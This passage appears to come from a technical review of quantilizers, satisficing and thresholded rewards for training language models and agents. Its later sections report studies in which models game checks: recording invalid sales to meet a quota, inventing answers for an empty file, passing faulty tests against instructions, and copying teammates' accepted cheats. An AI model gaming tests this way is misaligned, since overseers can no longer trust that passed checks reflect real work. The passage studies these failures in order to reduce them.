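This is the quantilizer's formula with q = s, so the two procedures are identical. In the sweater example, a threshold of 6.5 gives a quantilizer with q = 0.5, because half the answers pass. A threshold of 8 gives a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which always returns the bleach answer.

If a fraction s of drafts passes the threshold, the system needs 1/s drafts on average to find one that passes, and it can make any answer at most 1/s times likelier. If one draft in a million passes, the system needs a million drafts on average and can make a harmful answer up to a million times likelier. It still stops at the first acceptable answer, as Simon's decision maker does, but with a threshold this strict it is again optimizing strongly.

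The same threshold can also correspond to very different values of q on different requests. On an easy request, half of the drafts might pass, so expected harm at most doubles. On a hard one, only one in ten thousand might pass, so expected harm could be up to ten thousand times that of the base policy. Protection is therefore weakest on the hardest requests, even though nobody has changed a setting. A better base policy helps because more of its drafts pass.

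Limiting the number of drafts keeps the cap from growing. If the system returns nothing after 100 failed drafts, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely, because its chance of appearing among 100 drafts is at most 100 times its chance of appearing in one. The developer has to make sure that returning nothing is harmless.

The equivalence holds only while the drafts come from the base policy. Training a model to pass more often changes the policy that produces the drafts, and nothing then limits how much more likely an answer becomes than it was under the original base policy. The base policy also has to favor harmless actions. The satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem picks among all passing outcomes with equal probability. It is also a quantilizer, but its base policy makes dangerous outcomes as likely as any others.

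### When the score leaves out benefits too

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops the assumption that the proxy reward leaves out only harms. Carey writes the true reward as U + I, where U is the proxy reward and I is the unmeasured part, which can be positive or negative. The base policy comes from human demonstrations, and the average of I under it is at least −k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may forget to mention something in the instructions but will usually get it right in practice. Carey then compares strategies by their worst-case expected true reward.

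| Unmeasured part I | Best guarantee comes from | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | Average U in the top fraction − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Optimizing or imitating | Highest U − c, or average U under the base policy − k |
| No limit either way | Imitating | Average U under the base policy − k |

If c is zero, the first row gives Taylor's result. A positive c weakens the guarantee quickly. Suppose 99% of the base policy's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1, and the other 1% have an unmeasured harm of 99. These cancel, so the base policy looks harmless on average and k is zero. But if the harmful 1% has the highest proxy rewards, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those actions and causes a harm of 99 every time, without the benefits that offset it in the base policy.

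In the second row, an action can be worse than its score suggests by at most c. A designer can take the top action and accept a loss of up to c, or imitate the base policy and accept an average loss of up to k. No mixture of the two guarantees more than the better of them. Carey's theorem as printed states that no strategy guarantees more than either one. That can't be right, since the better of the two guarantees more than the worse, but the proof does support the weaker claim above.

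The third row is the most discouraging. If a policy makes any action even slightly more likely than the base policy does, that action could do unlimited harm. Under the base policy, unlimited benefits from another action could offset this harm, but the new policy makes that other action less likely. By this standard, the smallest improvement on imitation is as reckless as full optimization, which suggests that the standard is too strict to guide most decisions.

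The first row fits narrow tasks best. Sweater advice can achieve little beyond a clean sweater, so its unmeasured benefits are small. An agent that runs a laboratory makes ordinary decisions that could lead to a cure or an accident, so it is closer to the third row. According to MIRI, Taylor's 2016 paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

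Carey's analysis also counts against a common method, picking the single action with the best weighted sum of imitation and optimization scores. If the base policy takes that action once in a million times, always taking it makes it a million times more likely. When actions form a continuous range, such as the force on a robot's joint, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the possible harm has no limit.

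### Three games with misleading scores

Carey tested quantilizers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The three test environments were modified versions of standard ones, and each gave the agent a misleading proxy reward.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR, a car between two hills | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
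| Hopper-RR, a simulated hopping robot | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball-RR, an Atari game | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Human players provided the demonstrations, with 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward and trained a neural network to copy those in the top fraction. The imitator was a network trained to copy all the runs.

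The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three environments. They clearly beat the imitator, which was also a baseline, only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" doesn't hold for every baseline. Selecting the better runs can't explain the quantilizers' advantage over the reinforcement learners in those two games, because copying every run worked better.

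The results also don't follow the theory. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball has a guarantee, because the unmeasured part of its reward is a penalty and so can't be above zero. Yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't reliably raise even the proxy reward, so the networks were probably not copying the better runs well. With q = 0.01, only about four of the 380 pinball runs remain to learn from, compared with 38 in Hopper. Taylor's limit also assumes an exact quantilizer, and a network that copies a few runs imperfectly can take actions that no demonstrator would.

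### Random choice among high readings

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies faults that make a few states look much better than they are. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading by going into the shower, because the water shorts out its reward sensor. The paper's quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose reading reaches a threshold and stays there.

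Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and at most 0.1% of states have faulty readings. Everitt and colleagues also assume that at least 10% of states have a true reward of 0.9 or more, at least 5% have 0.95 or more, and so on. The best threshold is then 1 − √0.001, or 0.968. At least 3.2% of states pass it, so at most about one passing state in 32 is faulty. The agent's average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968 = 0.94. An agent that goes to the state with the highest reading could stay in the shower forever and earn no true reward.

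Acting at random isn't enough, because many actions can lead to the same bad outcome. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same faulty one. An agent that picks an action at random ends up in the faulty state 99% of the time, while one that picks between the two states at random ends up there half the time. The same problem could arise with text. A model can phrase one piece of bad advice in thousands of ways, and a random draw from the high-scoring answers is then likely to pick one of them.

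Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile had a reading of 1 but a true reward of 0, one or more good tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the rest 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard learning algorithm that mostly takes the action that looks best, and the softmax version chooses more randomly.

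| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agent is supposed to settle permanently on one tile, so a run should earn either about 0.9 or nothing. With four good tiles, it should pick the faulty one in a fifth of the runs and average 0.72, which fits the results. With one good tile, it should average 0.45 at all three thresholds, because the ordinary tiles meet none of them. The observed averages of 0.13 and 0.05 are too low to be due to chance, so the agent tested probably differed from the one in the theorem.

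Most tasks don't let an agent earn reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that chooses among policies that get their reward from different states, but they call it unsuitable for practical use because it needs far too much data, memory and computation. They are more hopeful about a boat-racing game in which an earlier agent drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly. Circling scored about 20% more than winning the race, so a quantilizing agent would probably have to give up only about that much score to choose from a large range of winning routes.

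### What counts as ordinary behavior

How well a quantilizer limits harm depends on its base policy. If 5% of the base policy's actions do serious harm and q is 0.05, the limit allows serious harm every time. The danger is greatest when harmful behavior is common and scores well. If many salespeople exaggerate, and exaggeration sells, a quantilizer that uses their pitches as its base policy will exaggerate more often than they do.

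A developer can remove known kinds of harm from the base policy before ranking what is left. This weakens the protection somewhat, because removing actions makes the remaining ones more likely. If a filter keeps half of the base policy and q is 0.1, an action can become up to 20 times as likely as it was under the original policy, instead of 10. The filter removes only the harms that somebody thought of, but the quantilizer still limits the others.

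A very safe base policy can be nearly useless. If people would find a good solution once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to find it reliably, which makes its limit on harm worthless. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well. MIRI accepts that choosing good strategies instead of the best ones reduces the benefits of a very capable system along with its risks.

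In practice, the base policy is likely to be a model that imitates people, and the limit on harm is then based on the harm the model would do, rather than the harm people would do. Ordinary behavior also changes over time. In response to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer, MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely do so if handing decisions to a maximizer were bizarre under its base policy. That was a safe assumption in 2016. People now delegate long tasks to AI agents every day, so a base policy that copies them would do the same, and MIRI's argument holds only if those agents aren't dangerous maximizers.

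### A maximizer with a few bits to spend

In 2021, a contributor to LessWrong argued that a quantilizer is only a maximizer with a limited output. Singling out one of 100 drafts takes about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100). A maximizer limited to a message of about that length would therefore score roughly as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its outputs and found that approach unsatisfactory, so the contributor judged quantilizers a failure as well.

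The argument is right that q measures how much selection takes place, but the two agents match only up to a fixed number of extra bits, which depends on how the messages encode plans. Thirty extra bits would change q by a factor of about a billion, making the guarantee useless.

The comparison also covers only how well the two agents score. A short message can do great harm if it starts a dangerous program. Whether a quantilizer would send it depends on how often the base policy does, which the argument leaves out. If the base policy outputs random bits, the objection succeeds, because short dangerous messages are about as likely as short harmless ones. Dangerous messages are much rarer when the base policy is to write what a careful person would.

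### Many small steps

Most agents make many choices, and the ratios multiply. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 acts ten times in a row, each step can become ten times more likely than under the base policy, so the whole sequence can become 10¹⁰ times more likely. An agent that quantilizes each step could therefore carry out a dangerous plan every time, even if the base policy would carry it out only once in ten billion attempts.

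Taylor illustrated the problem with an agent that buys or sells one share of stock each minute. The base policy tosses a coin, so no single choice can become more than twice as likely. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Through its trades, the agent could write any program that fits, including a dangerous AI. Language models have the same problem because they write answers one short piece of text at a time. Quantilizing each piece with q = 0.1 would allow a thousand-piece answer to become up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

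One solution is to rank and sample complete plans or answers instead of single steps. The cap then covers the whole sequence, but it leaves little room for improvement at each step. A total cap of 10 over ten steps allows an average ratio of only 1.26 per step, equivalent to a q of 0.79.

The other solution is to assume that harm adds up, so that each step does its own harm regardless of the others. If the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 at each of ten steps, its total is 0.01. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 then raises the total to at most 0.1, which is ten times as much rather than ten billion times. This works if the agent's earlier choices don't affect how risky the later steps are. The additive assumption excludes the stock-trading case, since no single trade there does any harm.

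Quantilal control, which Vanessa Kosoy worked out in 2018, extends this idea to tasks in which one choice affects the next. It assumes that the hidden harm depends only on which states the agent visits. For each state, it compares the share of time that the new policy spends there with the base policy's share. It then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average proxy reward − η · (largest ratio of new share to base share),

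where η is the base policy's average hidden harm. Suppose a delivery robot's base policy spends 2% of its time beside a staircase, and a faster policy spends 10% of its time there. If no other state has a higher ratio, the largest ratio is 5. With an η of 0.001, the faster policy is better only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 0.004, since the base policy itself has a ratio of 1.

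Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, as with ordinary optimization. If later rewards count for less by a fixed factor at each step, the policy can depend on the current state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose actions at random. These results require a finite set of states and a complete model of how actions lead from one state to another. In the stock-trading example, a state would have to include everything written in the file so far, so the number of states would be astronomical.

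### Building one

For short answers, a developer can build something close to a quantilizer today. The system draws N answers from the base policy and picks one at random from the m with the highest scores. Best-of-N is the case where m is 1. An answer y appears N · π₀(y) times on average among the N answers, and the system picks each copy with a probability of at most 1/m. No answer becomes more than N/m times as likely as under the base policy, so Taylor's limit on harm holds with q = m/N even though the result isn't an exact quantilizer. With 1,000 answers and a random pick from the top ten, the cap is 100.

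This takes many drafts for every answer and is impractical for an agent whose plans run to thousands of steps. Developers would prefer to train a model that behaves like a quantilizer from the start. In a 2026 exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. LessWrong's page on quantilizers likewise describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

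Researchers have built several similar methods, however. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines robot controllers that generate many candidate actions and take the one with the highest predicted score. The more candidates there are, the more this method favors actions whose scores are overestimated. One of the remedies the paper tests, with 75 candidates, is soft best-of-N. Unlike a quantilizer, it is more likely to choose actions with higher scores even within the top group.

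*Correlated Proxies* (2024) trains agents to raise the proxy reward without entering situations that are rare under the base policy. In its traffic simulation, an agent that optimized the proxy reward stopped cars indefinitely on highway on-ramps, which human drivers rarely do. The method compares how often the new policy and the base policy take each action in each state, as quantilal control does for states alone. But it uses the χ² divergence to limit the average ratio between these frequencies rather than the largest. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² divergence of 99. Another policy with the same χ² divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 1%. The quantilizer could raise it to only 0.01%, while a policy with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer could raise it to 38%.

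## Pass marks in the training of language models

Generating many drafts for every answer takes a lot of compute, so developers who want a model to meet a standard usually build the standard into its training objective. They may keep one quality above a minimum while maximizing another, use a reward that levels off, train on good-or-bad labels, or reward answers for passing a test. All of these methods have an acceptance threshold, but some still reward a model for going far beyond it.

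### A floor under one quality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually maximizes a single score. Safe RLHF (2023) trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Constrained RLHF, from the same year, puts upper limits on the scores themselves. It estimates the point at which raising a score stops improving the answers, and trains the language model not to go past it.

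SITAlign, the system in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, enforces a floor while the model writes, without retraining it. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens, has a baseline model finish the answer after each of them, and scores the results. It then looks for the token probabilities π that maximize

E[Q₁] − β · KL(π‖π₀), subject to E[Q₂] ≥ b.

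Here Q₁ is the helpfulness score that the finished answer can expect after a given token, Q₂ is its expected harmlessness score, and b is the threshold. Other qualities can have thresholds of their own. The solution gives each token z a probability proportional to

π₀(z) · exp((Q₁(z) + λ · Q₂(z)) / β).

The multiplier λ is the amount of helpfulness that training will give up for one more unit of harmlessness. It is zero if the answers' average harmlessness meets the floor without any weight on harmlessness, and otherwise just large enough to raise that average to the floor.

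Suppose an answer can continue in two equally likely ways, and β = 1. The risky continuation scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the careful one scores 1 for each. With no threshold, the system picks the careful one 27% of the time. A harmlessness threshold of 0.2 is already met, so λ is 0. A threshold of 0.5 requires λ = 1, and a threshold of 0.8 requires λ = 2.39. Even at 0.8, the system picks the risky continuation 20% of the time, because the threshold applies to average harmlessness.

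Finding λ exactly for every token would be slow, so SITAlign solves a quadratic approximation instead. This approximation can make the system miss a strict threshold even when the scores are correct. In the example, approximating around λ = 0 is nearly exact for a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.95 it gives 3.46 instead of 3.94, and the system picks the careful option only 92% of the time.

To choose a threshold, the researchers had a small model answer prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for testing safety. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12.

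The main comparison was with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and the win-tie rate is the share of comparisons that a method won or tied. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 points higher than the weighted-sum method's. With a floor on humor instead of harmlessness, the gain was about 10 points. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, so SITAlign gave up some harmlessness for more helpfulness, as it was designed to do.

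The researchers therefore used a contest to judge how well SITAlign's threshold method worked. The harmlessness threshold itself was partly based on a contest, because they set it where SITAlign won or tied half of its harmlessness comparisons with the baseline. If the baseline gives many harmful answers, SITAlign can meet the threshold while also giving many harmful answers. SITAlign also places no limit on helpfulness, and the paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

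Later methods constrain different things, and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) constrains reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *IR³* reconstructs a model's reward from the way training changed its answers, then breaks that reward into features. Features that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking count as suspect. Further training maximizes the rest of the reward while holding the suspect part below a ceiling, typically 10–20% of its original level. After each update, the weight of the penalty on the suspect part rises if that part is above the ceiling and falls if it is below. The ceiling covers only the kinds of reward hacking for which somebody has supplied examples.

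*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits disagreement between raters on each answer instead of on average. Suppose everyone rates one answer 8, while another gets 10 from four fifths of raters and 2 from the rest. The second has the higher mean, 8.4, but also a large "risk premium", which is the mean minus a cautious average that gives low ratings extra weight. With one natural setting, the premium is 8.4 − 3.6 = 4.8, so a limit of 1 would rule that answer out. But if every candidate exceeds the limit, the system ignores it and chooses from all of them.

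### Rewards that level off

A developer can also flatten the main reward at the top. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces an answer's score r(y) with

σ(r(y) − r(reference answer)),

averaged over several reference answers. This reward rises steeply at first and then levels off toward 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is also the probability of beating a reference answer, so it amounts to a win rate against fixed opponents.

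The reward gets flatter but never completely flat. If the reference answer to the sweater question scores 6.5, the bleach answer F earns a reward of 0.96 and the good answer E earns 0.71. When training has a KL penalty with β = 1, F ends up 1.3 times as likely as E, a large improvement on 9 times with the raw scores. But if the developer weakens the penalty to β = 0.1, F is about 12 times as likely as E, because F still has the highest reward.

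With a hard cap of 7, answers C, E, F and G all earn 7, so training has no reason to prefer F to E. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, object that a cap also erases real differences between good answers. They prove that when training has a KL penalty, a pass mark leads to the highest average score for the user of any reward between 0 and some bound B. Answers above the mark earn B and answers below it earn nothing.

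The reason is that a bounded reward can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most k = e^(B/β). To raise the average as much as possible, the developer should give the full boost to every answer that scores above the new average and none to those below. The best mark m is therefore the average score of the trained policy itself. It solves

Σ π₀(y) · w(y) · (r(y) − m) = 0,

where w(y) is k for answers that pass and 1 for those that fail. Wang, Lin and colleagues estimate it for each prompt from a few of the model's own answers, ten in their experiments.

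The table applies this formula to the sweater answers, using the proxy reward as the score.

| Boost k | Best pass mark | Answers that pass | Chance of bleach | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.70 | C, E, F, G, J | 13% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.83 | F, G | 36% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 9.29 | F | 92% | 0.5 |

The mark rises with the boost until only the bleach answer passes. A pass mark chosen this way is meant to maximize the average score with a limited reward, so it has little in common with Simon's satisficing. The theorem assumes the score is what the user wants, so protection against errors has to come from keeping B small, which limits how far the policy can move.

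In experiments with Qwen3-8B on Reddit-style prompts, a plain cap lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96 with one steering method and raised it from 3.26 to 3.29 with another. The new method, which smooths the pass mark, reached 3.37 and 3.40 respectively. But the same reward model both guided and graded the answers. A method that doesn't try to maximize the score should get a lower one, so these figures don't show that capping made the answers worse.

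A limited reward can also fail for a reason unrelated to its size. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid world. Each agent earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three "needs": to explore, to pick something up and to open a door. At each step, the reward for relieving needs is the drop in total unmet need. These drops add up to the starting value minus the final one, and the starting value is 0.75, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 this way.

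Metoyer then added a button that resets all needs to zero. The number of training runs that produced an agent that reliably reached the goal fell from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could still earn more than 0.75 by reaching the goal, and the best strategy was to press the button once or twice along the way. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each press restored success in every run. Without this penalty, the agents' behavior stayed close to random throughout, so the button seems to have prevented learning, and a capable language model might not have the same trouble. The result still shows that a learner won't necessarily avoid an exploit that earns less reward than the intended behavior.

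### Labels, tests and rubrics

Good-or-bad labels look like pure pass marks, but a reward model turns them into a graded score. Training adjusts the score R to maximize

Σ ln σ(R(y)) over good answers + Σ ln σ(−R(y)) over bad answers.

R(y) is then the log-odds that a rater would accept the answer, which supplies the zero point that comparisons lack. R has no upper limit, even though the labels it is built from have only two values. If a policy trains to maximize R, raising an answer's acceptance from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its score, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4. If the policy trains on the probability of acceptance instead, the first step adds 0.40 and the second only 0.09. Some methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, train the policy on the labels directly, though Zou and colleagues point out that these methods still largely assume one hidden score shared by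 everyone.

A rubric is a list of pass/fail tests, and the reward is often the share of items that an answer passes:

(1/n) · Σ vᵢ(y), where vᵢ is 1 if the answer passes item i and 0 if it doesn't.

Under a KL penalty, a single pass/fail test has an attractive property. If a fraction s of the base policy's answers pass, the exact solution gives each passing answer a probability of

π₀(y) · e^(1/β) / (s · e^(1/β) + 1 − s).

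As β approaches zero, this approaches π₀(y)/s, which is what sampling until an answer passes produces. With the sweater threshold of 6.5, the bleach answer's share therefore can't rise above 20%. Ideal training would make passing answers more likely without changing their relative odds. Without a KL penalty, the outcome depends on which passing answers training reinforces.

Real training can end up far from the ideal. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count. Nothing checks whether the response answers the request. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro could explain a topic well, but when it also had to include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

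Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained in five configurations, with the share of requirements met as the reward and a very weak KL penalty. On a test with new kinds of requirements, average success rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell by 1.3 points even on requests where the model already met the requirements before training, although the ideal solution would have left those answers much as they were. One model's answers also shrank from 485 tokens to 152, so training had moved the policy toward a different kind of passing answer with much less content.

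Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the starting model to measure how likely an answer would be as a response to the plain request, without the added requirements, and sets a lower and an upper limit on that likelihood. The lower limit is the likelihood of the starting model's original answer to the full request, and the upper limit is that of its answer to the plain request. An answer between the limits earns a small fixed bonus if it meets at least one requirement. An answer below the lower limit gets no bonus, and one above the upper limit gets no reward at all.

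The upper limit matters because likelihood is another imperfect score. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, one model learned to repeat itself, its answers became more than three times as long, and its quality score fell from 4.0 to 1.9. With both an upper and a lower limit, average success across the five configurations rose to 34.6% and quality was 4.6, slightly above its original level. Removing the upper limit lowered one model's quality to 3.5, and removing the lower limit reduced it to 2.2.

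### What each design still rewards

The designs differ in whether an output that has already reached the mark can earn more by going higher.

| Design | Reward for going above the mark | What the system still maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on a secondary quality | None once the average is above the floor | The primary score |
| Hard cap | None | How often outputs reach the cap |
| Reward that levels off smoothly | Small, but never zero | The chance of beating a reference answer |
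| Log-odds from good-or-bad labels | Unlimited | Certainty of acceptance |
| Single pass/fail test | None | How often outputs pass |
| Share of rubric items passed | Some, until every item passes | The average share |
| CALIF's likelihood band | None inside the band, and a penalty above it | The share of requirements met |

Only the hard cap, the single test, the floor and the band stop rewarding a higher score on the quality they apply to, and all four still leave something to maximize. Sampling until acceptance differs because it ends the search once an output passes and doesn't train the model to pass more often.

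### Searching for whatever the check accepts

When training rewards a high pass rate, any gap in the check becomes a way to earn reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests how often trained models use such gaps in tasks. Several of its eight settings have an explicit pass mark.

| Setting | The mark | What counts as gaming it |
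|---|---|---|
| Sales | A quarterly quota that the valid sales can't reach | Recording an invalid sale to reach it |
| Data entry | An answer in the right format for every task, although one task file is empty | Inventing an answer for the empty file |
| Programming (easy and hard versions) | A set of tests, one of which expects a wrong result | Submitting code that passes the wrong test |
| Multiple choice | A grader that gives the most points for a wrong answer | Choosing that answer |

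Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which mostly rewards answers that pass automatic checks on mathematics and code. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model's rate. Averaged over the settings, the relative increase was 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others.

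Part of this increase may come from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. But inventing a summary of an empty file takes little skill, and the later models more often mentioned that they could do so and still score well. Giving a model more room to reason increased gaming slightly on average, though results varied across settings. Letting models decline a task, or forbidding the specific exploit, reduced gaming substantially but didn't end it. These models date from 2025, so current models may game at different rates.

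In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of classic grid worlds into text games. Each game has an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In one, a dangerous shortcut is sometimes supervised. In another, the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. In a third, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles, although it is supposed to complete laps.

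| Game | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised shortcut | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomatoes | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

The first two games show the expected gap. The boat race is a less clear case of reward hacking. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one tile, but this earned less observed reward than Qwen's laps, so it was simply a poor strategy. The prompts didn't explain the goal or the rewards, so some of the failures may be due to confusion. When Çağatan and Zhao told a weaker Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. Confusion can also make a model look safe. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen did well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

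They then trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Training raised that reward without improving the hidden one, because the models settled on a nearby source of reward before trying a safer route.

Exploiting a gap in a check can also spread from one system to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Only 7% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

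An accepted cheat gives other agents both a working method and apparent permission. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label, and agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted". The method alone still had a strong effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

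The results varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mostly before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record showed it as accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which fraudulent proofs spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

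### Choosing the mark and keeping it current

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* acknowledges that acceptable thresholds vary between users, contexts and tasks, but its mark came from GPT-4's judgments of one small model's answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues compute the mark from the model's own answers, and Yoon and colleagues take both of their limits from the starting model. These marks are easy to set and adapt to each request. But nobody has decided that an answer at the mark is good enough for its purpose, and "no worse than before" is a weak standard if the earlier answers were bad.

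A stricter pass mark isn't always better. When SITAlign raised the harmlessness threshold, helpfulness kept falling, while the harmlessness win-tie rate rose slightly and then leveled off. CALIF met 10 points fewer of the requirements than ordinary training did, but many of the extra passes under ordinary training came with lower answer quality. On requests that a model learned to pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with ordinary training and by 0.28 with CALIF. A stronger KL penalty also protected quality in one model, but it shrank the improvement from training to less than one point.

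A pass mark also stops being useful for training as models improve. Yoon and colleagues used a common algorithm that compares each draft's reward with the average for a group of eight drafts answering the same request. If a model passes 95% of the time, all eight drafts pass on about two thirds of requests, and the model learns nothing from those requests. A satisficer would consider that a success. A developer who wants further progress will raise the mark, and doing so repeatedly amounts to slow maximizing.

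The meaning of a score can change too. About 90% of answers above −12 were harmless when they came from a model that nobody had optimized against that score. That may no longer hold after optimization, so a developer has to check fresh outputs from the current model by some other method. It is better to check early, since in Vaid's experiments a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

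## Best-of-N, top-fraction sampling and thresholds under equal pressure

Raising a threshold increases optimization pressure, and so does drawing more drafts for a contest. Comparing a strict threshold with a contest among a few drafts therefore reveals little about the two rules in general. A fair comparison holds the pressure equal, but there are several ways to measure pressure, and which rule performs better depends on the measure.

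### The winner depends on the measure

Suppose the proxy rewards of a base policy's drafts follow a standard normal distribution. Let u be a draft's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let z(u) be the score at that position. Best-of-100 multiplies the probability of a draft at position u by 100 · u⁹⁹, so its average proxy reward is

∫ z(u) · 100 · u⁹⁹ du ≈ 2.51, with u running from 0 to 1.

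The probability ratio reaches its maximum of 100 at the very top. The usual formula for best-of-N gives a KL divergence of 3.62 nats.

Sampling from the top 1% also makes the best outputs 100 times as likely, but it treats everything above the cutoff alike. The average of a standard normal variable above a cutoff c is φ(c)/q, where q is the fraction above the cutoff and φ(c) = e^(−c²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve there. For the top 1%, c is 2.33 and φ(c) is 0.0267, so the average is 2.67. Drawing drafts until one scores at least 2.33 gives the same result and takes 100 drafts on average. The threshold therefore has a higher average score than best-of-100, with the same maximum increase in any output's probability and the same average computation. A fixed set of 100 drafts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing nothing from the top 1%, whereas the threshold rule keeps drawing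 until it finds a draft that qualifies.

Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence reverses their order. Sampling from the top 1% moves ln 100 = 4.61 nats from the base policy, while best-of-100 moves 3.62. To match best-of-100, the fraction has to grow to e^(−3.62), or about 2.7%. The cutoff is then 1.93, the average is 0.0622/0.0269 = 2.31, and the largest ratio drops to 37.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is a third measure. It is the average squared distance between an output's probability ratio and 1:

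χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)².

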